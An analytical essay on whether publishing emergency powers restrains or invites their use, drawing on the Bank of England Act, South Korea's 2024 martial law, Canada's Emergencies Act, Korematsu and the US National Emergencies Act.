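# Whether publicly declared emergency powers deter or constrain their use

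## What it means to declare an emergency power

An emergency power is a power that an institution reserves for exceptional circumstances. *Securing Democracy?*, Khakee's comparative study of European states, describes governmental emergency powers as extraordinary powers beyond a government's normal constitutional role. Central banks, heads of state and the companies that develop artificial intelligence hold comparable powers. Some holders keep their powers secret or informal, while others declare them in a public statute or company policy, often with the conditions for using them. People disagree about whether this publicity restrains the holder, emboldens the holder or makes no difference.

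The British Treasury has a published emergency power over the Bank of England. Under the *Bank of England Act 1998*, the Bank decides monetary policy, chiefly interest rates, without instructions from ministers. But under section 19, the Treasury may give the Bank directions on monetary policy if the Treasury is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require them. Gordon Brown, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister) at the time, expected governments to use the power "rarely, if at all". *The Bank of England's statutory monetary policy objectives* (Salib and Ghazaleh, 2025) reports that no government has used it. New Zealand, Canada and Australia have similar powers.

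The fact that section 19 has never been used is, by itself, very little evidence of what publishing it has done, because several explanations fit. Ministers may have held back because Parliament and the markets can read the conditions. The Bank may have taken care never to give them cause to use it. Or perhaps no emergency was grave enough, and Britain's history would have been the same if the section had been kept secret.

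### Holder, target, audience and trigger

A *reserve power* is a power that someone keeps for exceptional circumstances. It is a *declared power* if its existence, and usually its conditions, are public before it is used. The *holder* is the person or body entitled to use it, here the Treasury. The *target* is whoever the holder would use it against, and whose behaviour may prompt its use, here the Bank. The *audience* is the voters, courts, legislators, markets and others who can reward or punish the holder. Section 19 is also an *override*, a power to set aside the decision of a body or system that normally decides for itself. One counterpart in AI is the *shutdown order*, an instruction to slow, suspend or switch off an AI model.

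The *trigger* is the stated condition under which the holder may or will act. Parliament deliberately left the trigger in section 19 undefined. When members of Parliament pressed for examples in 1997, the responsible minister thought that Black Wednesday, when sterling was forced out of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism in 1992, would not have qualified, but that an event like the Gulf War, with its effect on oil supplies, might have. An expert witness to a House of Lords inquiry explained in MNI's *Banks Helpless Against Any BOE Reserve Change* that no court has since settled the matter. Deliberate vagueness about when a holder will use a known power is called *constructive ambiguity*.

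The vague wording gives the Treasury considerable discretion. The legal test is whether the Treasury is satisfied that circumstances are extreme, and Salib and Ghazaleh expect judges to be reluctant to substitute their own view. An institution that decides whether its own emergency power applies can make a doubtful case qualify by describing it differently.

Targets also differ in how much control they have over the event that triggers the power. A company facing a penalty for breaking a safety rule can obey the rule, but the Bank could hardly prevent a war that cuts off oil. Publishing a declaration can make the trigger rarer only if a reader can affect whether it occurs.

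### What becomes public

The existence of a power, the conditions for using it and each actual use are separate facts, and a holder can publish one without the others. An older British power over the same bank is an example. When Parliament nationalised the Bank in 1946, it allowed the Treasury to give whatever directions it thought "necessary in the public interest" after consulting the Governor, the Bank's head. The provision is public, but it has no trigger beyond the public interest, and Salib and Skinner (2020) point out in *Executive Override of Central Banks* that the Treasury has no legal duty to tell Parliament or the public when it gives a direction. Hugh Dalton, the Chancellor who took the law through Parliament, expected to publish most directions but wanted to be able to keep them secret in a war or a grave international crisis. A later Chancellor, George Osborne, said in 2011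 that none of his predecessors had used the power, and outsiders have to rely largely on assurances like his.

Section 19 is public in all these respects. The Treasury must act by a formal order and lay it before Parliament. The order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it, not counting dissolutions or adjournments of more than four days, and it ends after three months in any case. Canada sets a low threshold for using its power but requires every use to be made public. The Bank of Canada Act allows the minister to issue a directive if consultation fails to resolve a disagreement with the Bank over monetary policy. The minister must publish the directive at once and put it before Parliament within fifteen days.

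Officials can hold power that no published law gives them. No American statute lets the Treasury override the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, on monetary policy, yet Salib and Skinner describe a history of presidents and the Treasury directing it informally, with little formal oversight. Judging the effect of publication therefore requires comparing the declared power with whatever power the holder would otherwise have had, which may well be undeclared and wider in scope.

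### Permissions, limits and promises

A declaration can connect the power to the trigger, T, in different ways:

- A *permission* has the form "I may act if T".
- A *limit* has the form "I will act only if T".
- A *promise* has the form "I will act whenever T".

If the holder of an emergency power has declared only a permission to act when condition T occurs, the holder can then act or do nothing without breaking a commitment. A holder who has declared a limit breaks it by acting without T, and one who has promised to act breaks the promise by doing nothing when T occurs. The penalty an audience imposes on a holder who goes against a public statement is called an *audience cost*, and political scientists have tried to measure its size.

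Suppose *b* is the holder's net gain from using the power on a given occasion, before counting any audience cost. With no declaration, the holder acts whenever *b* is above zero. A limit attaches an audience cost *c* to action outside the trigger, so the holder acts there only if *b* is greater than *c*. A promise attaches an audience cost *k* to inaction inside the trigger, so the holder acts there whenever *b* is greater than −*k*, including on some occasions when it would otherwise not act. A declaration of the form "if and only if T" combines a limit and a promise, so it discourages use outside the trigger and encourages use inside it.

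Section 19 of the Bank of England Act 1998 is worded as a permission ("may… if"), but its legal effect is closer to a limit, because the Act also removed monetary policy from the Treasury's general power of 1946 to direct the Bank. Without extreme economic circumstances, ministers who want to dictate interest rates need a new law. The section does not commit the Treasury to using the power, so a Chancellor who left it unused in the worst slump in a century would not breach it.

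Audiences do not always respect these distinctions. Tax Research UK's *The government can set interest rates* (2022), a blog post written as mortgage costs were rising, quoted section 19 against ministers who were blaming the Bank. The post argued that millions of unaffordable mortgages must count as an economic emergency, so the Treasury had the power to intervene and should use it. This is only one blogger's view, and the Treasury did not intervene, but it shows a published permission being used as a reason to demand action.

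There is better evidence that narrow conditions on a power reduce the pressure to use it. Members of Parliament have urged the Treasury to use its broad 1946 power to publish the Governors' salaries, to make the Governor testify about the collapse of Barings bank and, in 1953, to get the Queen's portrait onto banknotes in time for her coronation. Salib and Skinner find far less pressure to use the later powers, which have stricter conditions. A minister without a sweeping power can tell an angry constituent that the decision is the Bank's.

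Losses of this kind matter only if people expect them. A *credible commitment* is a statement about future conduct that others believe because the speaker would lose more by breaking it than by keeping it. Nigel Lawson, then Chancellor, described one in 1988 when he proposed an independent Bank of England to Margaret Thatcher. He conceded that any later government could repeal the law making it independent. But he argued that merely announcing a repeal would damage market confidence so much that a government would be extremely reluctant to try it.

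### The arithmetic of publication

The probability that a holder uses a power in a given year is the sum of two parts:

P(use) = P(T)·P(use|T) + P(not T)·P(use|not T)

Here P(T) is the probability that the trigger occurs, P(use|T) is the probability of use if it does, and P(use|not T) is the probability if it does not. The equation is an identity, so it holds under every theory of emergency powers. It also holds before the holder announces the trigger, provided that T stands for the same condition before and after.

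Publication can change every term. Targets and markets may change their behaviour, which raises or lowers P(T) and shifts P(not T) in the opposite direction. A promise, or the political cover that a written rule provides, may raise P(use|T). A limit may lower P(use|not T), while growing familiarity with the power may raise it. The figures below are invented to show how the terms combine.

| | Chance of trigger in a year | Chance of use if it occurs | Chance of use if it does not | Overall chance of use | Share of uses inside the trigger |
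|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 64% |
| After, favourable case | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.066 | 86% |
| After, unfavourable case | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.177 | 81% |

For the first row, the sum is 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.125, or one use every eight years. The holder uses the power about once every fifteen years in the favourable case and more than once every six years in the unfavourable case.

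In both of the later rows, the holder nearly always acts when the trigger occurs and seldom acts otherwise. Overall use differs mostly because the trigger's probability differs. If that probability had stayed at 0.10, overall use would have been 0.104 with the favourable figures for the holder's conduct and 0.131 with the unfavourable ones, both close to the starting rate. A study of how faithfully holders follow their published conditions could therefore miss the larger effect, which comes from people reading the declaration and adjusting to it.

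The last column can also mislead, because in the unfavourable case the share of uses inside the trigger rises from 64 to 81 per cent even though the holder uses the power far more often. An observer who examined only the occasions of use would see better compliance and might report that publication had worked.

### Deterrence, constraint and too little use

"Deter" covers two effects. Publication may deter a target, so that the trigger arises less often, or it may deter the holder from using the power. To "constrain" is to keep use within the limits. These include the trigger and may also include duration and procedure, such as the three-month limit and the parliamentary vote in section 19. The identity does not measure duration or procedure. In the unfavourable case above, there is more constraint and less deterrence than before publication.

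Less use is not always better. Publication could make the holder so wary that it acted in only 40 per cent of emergencies. If the yearly chance of an emergency were still 0.10 and the chance of use in a year without one were 0.01, the overall chance of use would be 0.049, lower than in any row of the table. But the holder would fail to act in an emergency in six years out of a hundred, compared with two before publication.

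Alistair Darling faced something like this choice as Chancellor in 2007. He believed the Bank was responding too slowly to the start of the financial crisis, and Salib and Skinner quote his recollection of being "so desperate" that he asked officials whether he could order it to act. They advised that using the 1946 power might be legally possible. Darling held back because he feared that a public row with the Governor would be disastrous then. If he was right about the Bank, the power failed when it was needed. Parliament later gave the Treasury a more precise power for crises that put public money at risk.

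Dominic Cummings, the Prime Minister's adviser during the 2020 pandemic, later testified that officials had discussed finding emergency powers to make the Bank of England buy government debt if lenders panicked. The Chancellor denied that he or Treasury officials had attended meetings on using the override. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's Governor, said that he had heard no such discussion and that using the power would have been "a catastrophic mistake". One would expect the head of the Bank to object, but the objection is serious because, as Salib and Ghazaleh note, a direction suspends the Bank's legal duty to maintain price stability.

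In a 1992 model by the economist Susanne Lohmann, as Salib and Skinner summarise it, society does better if the government can override an independent central bank after a large supply shock, provided that doing so damages the government politically. The prospect of that damage deters casual use, but the government can still use the power when a shock justifies it.

### Five views

Five views of what publication does to a reserve power differ mainly over which terms of the identity move, and in which direction.

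- Published limits restrain the holder, because an audience that knows the conditions can recognise a breach and punish it, which lowers use outside the trigger.
- Writing a power down invites its use, because officials then have a lawful, ready-made tool where they would once have had to improvise or ask for new authority.
- The holder of an announced power seldom has to use it, because targets who know the consequences keep away from the trigger.
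- Published thresholds bring emergencies on, because some targets press right up to the line and others rush to protect themselves before the holder can act.
- Politics decides, in that the holder's interests, its opponents' strength and the gravity of events determine when it acts, and the published text moves none of the terms very much.

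## The view that published limits restrain the holder

Published limits can restrain a holder only if voters, legislators, judges and officials would punish the holder for breaking them. Each of them runs a risk in confronting a government that has just claimed emergency powers. Anyone who holds this view therefore has to explain why people who would stay quiet about an unwritten limit would act together to defend a written one.

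### Weingast's coordination game

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), the political scientist Barry Weingast treats enforcing citizens' rights as a coordination problem. People who would resist an abuse if others joined them may all stay quiet because they cannot be sure that others will.

A small game with invented numbers shows the problem. Two groups of citizens, A and B, face a holder who has used an emergency power outside its limits. Each group's payoff is 4 if the limits are intact and 2 under the abuse. Resisting lowers a group's payoff by 1 and works only if both groups resist. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

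| | B resists | B stays quiet |
|---|---|---|
| A resists | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A stays quiet | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

If both groups resist, they restore the limits and each gets 3. If A resists alone, it bears the burden of resisting, changes nothing and gets 1. Both groups would rather resist together than put up with the abuse, but each does better by staying quiet if the other does. If A thinks B will resist with probability *p*, it can expect 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, from resisting and 2 from staying quiet, so it resists only if *p* is above one half.

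A published limit can raise *p* by giving A and B the same standard for judging when the government has gone too far. Without one, both may believe that it has, but neither knows what standard the other is using. Dragu and Polborn stress that the rule must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Their model concerns the officials whom a government asks to carry out an abuse, and who watch one another as citizens do. They conclude that publicising human rights laws can improve a government's compliance by changing what officials expect of their colleagues. This supports publicity in particular, because a limit that few people have heard of cannot coordinate anyone.

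A holder who expects both groups to resist has nothing to gain from the abuse. The limit is then what Weingast calls self-enforcing, because respecting it is in the holder's own interest.

Weingast adds that citizens are not all in the same position, which makes coordination harder. Suppose that the holder abuses only A and leaves B with its full 4. B now gets 4 by staying quiet and 3 by helping A, so a shared line is no longer enough to make B help. B has a reason to help only if it expects to be abused later and believes that stopping the holder now would prevent that. Emergency measures often fall on one part of the population, so this version of the game may be more realistic.

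### Ackerman's rising majorities

In *The Emergency Constitution*, written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the law professor Bruce Ackerman (2004) proposed a way to give legislative minorities a say in whether an emergency continues. He wanted governments to be able to reassure a frightened public without keeping their new powers permanently. Under his scheme, the executive may act alone for at most one week, or two if the legislature is not sitting. The emergency then lapses unless a majority of legislators approves it, and each renewal needs a larger majority than the last. The table applies his percentages to a chamber of 300 in which everyone votes.

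| Stage | Duration | Votes needed to continue | Votes that can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive alone | Up to 1 week (2 if the legislature is not sitting) | None | – |
| First approval | 2 or 3 months | 151 (simple majority) | 150 |
| First renewal | 2 months | 180 (60%) | 121 |
| Second renewal | 2 months | 210 (70%) | 91 |
| Each later renewal | 2 months | 240 (80%) | 61 |

After six or seven months, 61 of 300 members can end the emergency. The government cannot get around this by letting the emergency lapse and declaring a new one, because the threshold for a new declaration falls only gradually, on the same timetable.

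Ackerman expects the later votes to affect conduct from the start. A president who will soon need the opposition's support has a reason to use the power cautiously, and legislators who backed the emergency at first can later oppose it without looking weak. He would give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees and immediate access to all documents, to stop the executive from winning votes by hiding its mistakes.

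He does not believe that written conditions bind on their own. In a panic, he argues, a president can always find clever lawyers to stretch the wording, and the public will pay more attention to the danger than to the legal dispute. The conditions start to matter when the president has to keep returning to the legislature. If the facts no longer fit the stated trigger, undecided members have a respectable reason to vote no.

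There is little direct evidence on whether Ackerman's scheme would work. His historical inspiration is the Roman Republic, where the consul who appointed a dictator could not choose himself and the dictator's term ended after six months. About ninety men held the office over three hundred years and none overstayed, although Ackerman thinks the model unsuited to modern politics. The nearest modern example he found was South Africa, which requires the votes of 60 per cent of the National Assembly for renewals after the first few months. But the governing African National Congress had won 266 of the 400 seats in 1999, more than the 240 required, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without opposition votes.

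### South Korea, December 2024

Article 77 of South Korea's constitution limits when the president may declare martial law and lets legislators end it. The president may declare it in war, armed rebellion or a similar national emergency, if military necessity or public order requires it. *Bar Association and Minbyeon Issue Urgent Statement on Martial Law*, in The Asia Business Daily, quotes this wording. The president must notify the National Assembly without delay and must lift martial law if a majority of all its members requests it.

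President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in a televised speech late on 3 December 2024, claiming that there were "anti-state forces" in the opposition parties. Soldiers arrived at parliament by helicopter and tried to storm the chamber, while citizens, staff and lawmakers barricaded the entrances (Regan, Seo and Bae, *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence*, 2026). Of the 300 members, 190 were present, and all of them voted to end martial law (Library of Congress, 2024). Yoon backed down within six hours.

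People used the published rule that night much as Weingast's argument predicts. Before the vote, The Asia Business Daily's *The Key to Lifting Martial Law Is Securing a Majority* explained that a majority of members could end the decree, and reported that the opposition Democratic Party and Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's own party, both planned to demand this. After the vote, the newspaper reported, Han asked Yoon to lift martial law "in accordance with the Constitution". Rival parties therefore had the same procedure to follow, with a publicly known threshold of 151 votes.

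They might have turned out even without Article 77. The opposition controlled the Assembly and had good reason to fight a decree aimed at it. Television showed the soldiers live. It was also the first martial law since 1980, the year of the Gwangju uprising, and many Koreans already knew what troops in parliament might mean. The clause probably helped people settle quickly on a vote as the way to end martial law, but in this case its effect cannot be separated from the effects of party interest and historical memory.

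The mechanism that Dragu and Polborn describe has less support. The defence minister and the heads of the national and Seoul police all took part, and courts later convicted them. Publicity may have made some junior officers hesitate, but it did not lead these senior officials to refuse.

The main objection to publishing limits, which Korea also illustrates, is that a would-be abuser can read them to find out which institution to disable first. Koo, in *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection*, reports that prosecutors accused Yoon of using troops and police to seal off the Assembly so that members could not vote down his decree. The blockade might have worked, since the motion would have fallen one vote short if another 40 of the 190 members had been kept out. In the game above, a blockade raises the cost of resistance. If the cost rises from 1 to 1.5, A resists only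 if it is at least 75 per cent sure that B will too.

Still, hiding the rule would have given the Assembly little protection, because a president who wants to rule without the opposition has reason to close parliament regardless of the law on martial law. Publication also made the attack easier to recognise as a breach. Lawyers can argue over whether a political deadlock is a national emergency similar to war, but sending soldiers into the body entitled to end martial law is much harder to defend. According to The Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026), the trial judges rejected Yoon's justification for the decree but treated the dispatch of troops to the Assembly as the core of the case.

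The objection has more force against the specific rule in Article 77. Korean martial law continues until the Assembly votes to end it, so a president gains by preventing the vote. Under Ackerman's scheme, an emergency lapses unless the legislature votes to continue it, so a president who shut the legislature would lose the legal basis for the emergency within a week or two. The weakness of his rule is that a president could do a great deal of damage in the first week. A constitution could combine the two rules by making emergencies expire automatically and letting a majority of the legislature end them sooner.

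The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025 after finding that his martial law decree lacked legal grounds and broke the required procedures. On 19 February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. In July the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence, which is now final, for violating cabinet members' right to deliberate, falsifying the martial law proclamation and using presidential guards to resist arrest. Yoon has appealed the life sentence, arguing that he meant only to warn the opposition. The Seoul High Court will rule on 26 January 2027, and prosecutors have again asked for the death penalty, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

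Yoon had some warning of what he was risking, because in 1996 Korean courts had sentenced a former president, Chun Doo-hwan, to death for leading an insurrection, and then to life imprisonment on appeal. Neither that precedent nor the published limits deterred Yoon from declaring martial law, but the limits did act as a constraint by helping others to cut it short. Voters chose his liberal rival, Lee Jae Myung, as president in June 2025, although an election cannot show how many of them were punishing the breach itself. Survey experiments are better suited to that question.

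Publishing the conditions for martial law may even have given Yoon a reason to provoke a crisis. He is appealing against a 30-year sentence in another case, in which prosecutors accused him of ordering drone flights over North Korea in 2024 to raise tensions and create grounds for martial law. His lawyers say the flights were a response to North Korea's launches of balloons carrying rubbish, as the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) reports. If the accusation is true, the limit made Yoon less likely to declare martial law without the required crisis partly by encouraging him to create one.

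### Canada's Emergencies Act

In Korea the crucial breach was obvious within minutes. Canada has spent more than four years arguing about whether there was one at all.

In 1988 the Canadian Parliament replaced the War Measures Act with the Emergencies Act. The Federal Court of Appeal (2026) explained that the new Act defined its terms narrowly to prevent the abuses committed under the older law. According to CityNews' *Feds appealing use of Emergencies Act during 'Freedom Convoy' at Supreme Court* (2026), a national emergency must be an urgent, critical and temporary situation that seriously endangers Canadians' lives, health or safety, exceeds what a province can handle, and cannot be dealt with effectively under any other Canadian law. To declare a public order emergency, ministers need reasonable grounds to believe that there is a threat to national security, which the Act ties to serious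 violence.

Section 58 of Canada's *Emergencies Act* also requires ministers to give each House of Parliament their reasons for declaring an emergency, along with a motion to confirm the declaration, within seven sitting days of making it. The government must call an inquiry within 60 days after the emergency ends, and the inquiry's report must reach Parliament within 360 days after it ends.

No government used the Act for more than 33 years, a period that included the aftermath of September 2001 and most of the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic. This only weakly supports the view that tight limits restrain the holder, because governments had also rarely used the looser War Measures Act. They used it three times in 74 years, or about once every 25 years, in the two world wars and the October Crisis of 1970, when separatists in Quebec kidnapped a British diplomat and a provincial minister.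 The difference is too small to attribute to the drafting, which is one reason to compare many countries statistically.

Prime Minister Justin Trudeau's government invoked Canada's Emergencies Act on 14 February 2022. Protesters against COVID-19 restrictions, many in large trucks, had blocked the streets around Parliament for weeks, and others had blocked border crossings. The emergency measures restricted public assemblies and directed banks to freeze assets. The government complied with the Act's reporting duties, and Justice Paul Rouleau led the inquiry the Act requires.

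In February 2023 Rouleau concluded "with reluctance" that the government had met the Act's very high threshold, as CTV News' *Trudeau met threshold to invoke Emergencies Act, commission finds* reported. He did not find the factual basis overwhelming, and he accepted that reasonable and informed people could disagree. In January 2024 the Federal Court judge Richard Mosley did disagree, ruling that there had been no national emergency to justify using the Act. In January 2026 three judges of the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously upheld his decision, and also found that the measures had infringed freedom of expression and the right against unreasonable search.

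The appeal judges refused to treat economic disruption as serious violence. Apart from a weapons cache at Coutts, Alberta, they found little hard evidence of violence or threats of it, and police had cleared most of the blockades without the Act. Canada's security service had advised that there was no threat to national security. Cabinet was free to disagree, but it invoked the Act without the alternative assessment that a senior official had requested. The judges also drew on evidence from the inquiry, according to *Not Such an Emergency*, a post on the legal blog Administrative Law Matters whose author assisted lawyers for one of the challengers. So the duties to give reasons and hold an inquiry produced material that challengers could use in court.

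The wording of the trigger mattered here. The British Treasury need only be satisfied that economic circumstances are extreme, whereas Canadian ministers must have reasonable grounds, which judges can test against the evidence. The limit still did not stop ministers from using the power in 2022, and the first ruling against the government came almost two years later. If the Act restrains any cabinet through the courts, it will be a later one that takes those rulings into account.

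It is not yet clear what a cabinet considering emergency powers will learn from the court rulings on Canada's Emergencies Act. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed in October 2026 to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals by two of the challengers. Global News' *Supreme Court to hear federal appeal over use of Emergencies Act* reports that the government, in its request for a hearing, argued that the lower courts had judged with hindsight instead of asking whether officials acted reasonably on what they knew. Eyre, who argues the challengers' case in *Trudeau's ultimate overreach*, concedes that nobody who invoked the Act will go to jail or face other sanctions, but hopes that a defeat in the Supreme Court would make politicians "think twice". That political penalty would be small compared with a life sentence, and smaller still if the government wins.

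Canada also shows how a published condition can fail to coordinate people. Rouleau and four judges studied the same statute and much of the same evidence but disagreed about whether the government had exceeded the statute's limits. Citizens in February 2022 could hardly have been confident that their neighbours would recognise a breach. In Weingast's game, that uncertainty keeps *p* low. South Koreans had a simpler test, because they could count the votes and see whether the president obeyed.

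Neither case allows a comparison between a public limit and a secret one. The War Measures Act was also a public statute, so the Canadian reform of 1988 can show only what happens when a legislature tightens conditions that people can already read. Publication allowed citizens' groups to cite the conditions in a lawsuit, but the groups also needed independent judges and a test the judges were willing to apply.

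## The view that writing a power down invites its use

People who distrust written emergency powers often start from the danger that judges, who can hold a government to a power's published conditions, can also approve a doubtful use of it. The next holder of the power can then cite that approval. US Supreme Court justice Robert Jackson described this danger in a 1944 dissent.

### Jackson's loaded weapon

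In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of Fred Korematsu, an American citizen of Japanese descent who had stayed in an area of the West Coast after the army ordered everyone of Japanese ancestry to leave. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, thought the Court's approval more dangerous than the order. He argued that a military order seldom outlasts the emergency and that a later commander can revoke it. But a judgment that finds the order constitutional stays in the law, he wrote, and its principle "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any authority with a plausible claim of urgent need.

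Jackson's example was a decision from a year earlier upholding a curfew on citizens of Japanese ancestry, in which the Chief Justice had written that the Court was deciding nothing beyond the curfew. In Korematsu's case, the majority relied on that decision to justify forcing people from their homes. Jackson pointed out that the same reasoning could justify holding them in camps indefinitely.

He was writing about a precedent, but the argument extends to published powers in general. If an official takes a drastic measure without clear authority, subordinates may refuse to carry it out and the people it harms may sue. A statute that covers the measure removes most of this risk, so the official will act for a smaller benefit. Whoever proposes the next measure can cite this one and needs to show only that the new situation resembles the old. After several such steps, officials may be calling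 situations emergencies that the drafters would never have accepted as such.

Legal cover raises the chance that a holder will use the power when its trigger has not been met, which is one of the terms in the identity for P(use). But a holder who has stretched the definition of the trigger will report that the trigger was met.

Jackson would have refused to convict Korematsu, but he did not want judges to stop the army. He thought they could not assess military necessity, since they would have to take the commander's word for it. He expected the main restraint on commanders to come from the political judgment of their contemporaries and the moral judgment of history. In *Justice Jackson's Korematsu Dissent*, Barrett (2005) praises his candour about how little courts can do against wartime power. The political and moral restraint Jackson relied on came too late for the people in the camps,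 but no later American government has used the precedent to remove a whole ethnic group, and the Court disowned the decision in 2018.

### How emergency powers become ordinary

*Chaos and Rules* (Oren Gross, 2003) collects cases in which emergency measures outlasted their original purpose or expanded beyond it. In 1988 the British government restricted the right to silence in Northern Ireland, arguing that terrorists were exploiting it, but the new rules applied to every criminal suspect there. Six years later Parliament adopted almost identical rules for England and Wales. Gross argues that people who had accepted the first restriction found it hard to oppose the second.

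In Israel, a 1948 ordinance allowed the government to issue emergency regulations. Ministers used it sparingly, mostly for security, until the early 1970s. After the 1973 war, they began using it almost routinely in labour disputes and monetary matters. One scholar whom Gross cites found that ministers often ordered strikers back to work when nothing was urgent, because an order was easier than negotiating.

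The Israeli text had been available through 25 years of restraint, so it cannot explain the timing. War and its economic aftermath probably explain more of it. But the use of a security power against strikers fits the argument that officials will use a convenient tool once they have it.

Opponents of a power may also change their minds once they hold it. As opposition leader in 1951, Menachem Begin condemned emergency regulations inherited from British rule as Nazi and tyrannical. His government later reformed the rules on detention but maintained that a state under siege could not give up special measures.

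### Gross's extra-legal model

Gross concludes that some drastic powers should stay out of the law. Under this proposal, officials who believe a catastrophe leaves them no choice may break the law, provided they openly admit what they did. The public, directly or through its representatives, then decides whether to ratify their actions or punish them. This makes each use public but leaves the power unwritten, so later officials have no text to interpret more broadly.

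Gross uses the example of a suspect who knows where a bomb is hidden. He would keep an absolute ban on torture because he expects any legal exception to spread. He also expects interrogators to break the ban in such a case, and he would make them admit it and face the consequences.

Uncertainty about whether the public will ratify an act is supposed to deter officials from using emergency powers casually. If the probability of ratification is *r* and the penalty for being refused is *s*, an official who acts and discloses the act faces an expected penalty of (1 − *r*)*s*, and so acts only if the gain, *b*, is larger. With invented values of 0.8 for *r* and 10 for *s*, the gain must exceed 2. An official whose written power covers the case acts for any gain above zero.

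Gross finds an early version of his model in a naval case. During hostilities with France, Congress authorised the seizure of ships sailing to French ports. President John Adams's order also covered ships sailing from them, and Captain George Little seized a Danish-flagged ship leaving a French port. In 1804 the Supreme Court held Little liable for damages even though he had followed the president's order. Congress later reimbursed him. The case shows that ruling an act illegal and ratifying it can be separate decisions, but the captain bore the risk of following the president's order.

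Critics doubt that the public would judge such cases well. *Secrets and Lies*, an article on intelligence agencies, associates this objection with the legal scholar David Dyzenhaus. In this view, Gross misunderstands the rule of law, underestimates how well a constitution can cope with a crisis and expects too much of a frightened public. Gross himself reports that the American government almost routinely pays the damages when officials lose lawsuits over constitutional violations. If officials can count on similar forgiveness, *r* is close to 1 and the threshold for acting falls almost to zero.

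Officials may also prefer to hide what they did, a problem that *Secrets and Lies* examines. If the chance of discovery is 10 per cent and the penalty for a concealed breach is 15, the expected penalty for concealment is 1.5, compared with 2 for disclosure. Making disclosure the better choice would then require either a much heavier penalty for concealment or a higher chance of discovery.

Leaving a power unwritten does not prevent precedents either. In July 1861 Abraham Lincoln told Congress that he had taken his first Civil War measures, "whether strictly legal or not", trusting it to ratify them. Congress largely did so the following month. Lincoln later argued that necessity had made otherwise unconstitutional measures lawful. Gross acknowledges that later presidents adopted this argument, claiming that the Constitution already gave them emergency powers. Lincoln's actions thus helped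 his successors claim that they did not need Congress to ratify such measures.

### The National Emergencies Act

Congress took a different course in 1976, when it tried to control emergency powers by regulating how presidents declare emergencies. The journalist Becky Little recounts that a Senate committee had found four emergencies still in force, including Franklin Roosevelt's bank emergency of 1933. The committee had also found nearly 470 emergency provisions in federal statutes.

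The National Emergencies Act ended the four emergencies and set rules for new ones. The president must declare an emergency, publish the declaration and specify which statutory powers it activates. The emergency expires after a year unless the president renews it, and Congress must consider every six months whether to end it. Under the original Act, a simple majority in each chamber could end an emergency without the president's signature.

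The National Emergencies Act does not define an emergency, and the powers come from other statutes. A declaration gives the president access to more than 130 of these powers, according to *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO.

The Supreme Court removed the strongest check in 1983. In *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, it ruled that Congress could not use such resolutions to overturn executive decisions without presenting them to the president. To end an emergency, Congress must now pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, so a president can keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators. Ackerman's scheme would instead allow a determined minority to end an emergency.

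In 2019 both chambers of Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto. The U.S. Code's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies* records that Congress ended the COVID-19 emergency by law in April 2023, but by then it had lasted three years.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that presidents had declared 91 emergencies under the National Emergencies Act by February 2026 and that more than half were still in effect. The oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979. It expires each year unless the president renews it, and presidents have done so every year. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* lists the latest renewal as November 2025.

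Presidents have taken new powers over Americans less often than these numbers suggest. Most of the declarations activate the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, usually to impose sanctions on foreigners. Congress gave presidents that power for use in peacetime, but they must declare an emergency to use it. The long list supports Gross's point that emergencies become routine. It does not show whether publishing the powers encouraged presidents to use them, because the loss of the legislative veto would also make emergencies last longer.

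Reformers have proposed limiting how long emergencies can last and repealing some standing powers. *Bill Would Require Congressional Approval of “National Emergencies”* (Aftergood, 2019) describes a 2019 bill that would end an emergency after 30 days unless Congress approved it. A later bill in the U.S. Congress would allow 20 sitting days. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* proposes limiting emergencies to two years and repealing standing powers for situations in which Congress could act quickly enough itself. Only repeal would remove Jackson's “loaded weapon”, because the bills would leave the powers in place and make them harder to keep using.

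### The tariff cases

IEEPA allows the president to "regulate" imports in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. For 48 years no president used it to impose tariffs. In February 2025 President Trump imposed them on Canada, Mexico and China, citing illegal drugs. In April he announced tariffs of at least 10 per cent on imports from almost every trading partner, with higher rates for many countries. His declaration cited "large and persistent" annual trade deficits, though a persistent deficit is hard to describe as extraordinary.

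The legal argument for the tariffs shows how an old use of a power can support a new one. President Richard Nixon imposed a temporary surcharge on imports in 1971. An appeal court upheld it in 1975 under the words "regulate … importation" in the law that preceded IEEPA, and IEEPA repeats those words. Half a century later, the government cited that decision to defend worldwide tariffs. It also relied on a 1981 case about the Iran crisis, in which a written power helped justify an act outside its terms. The Supreme Court found that IEEPA did not authorise the suspension of Americans' legal claims against Iran, but upheld the suspension anyway, partly because it took the statute as a sign that Congress accepted broad executive action.

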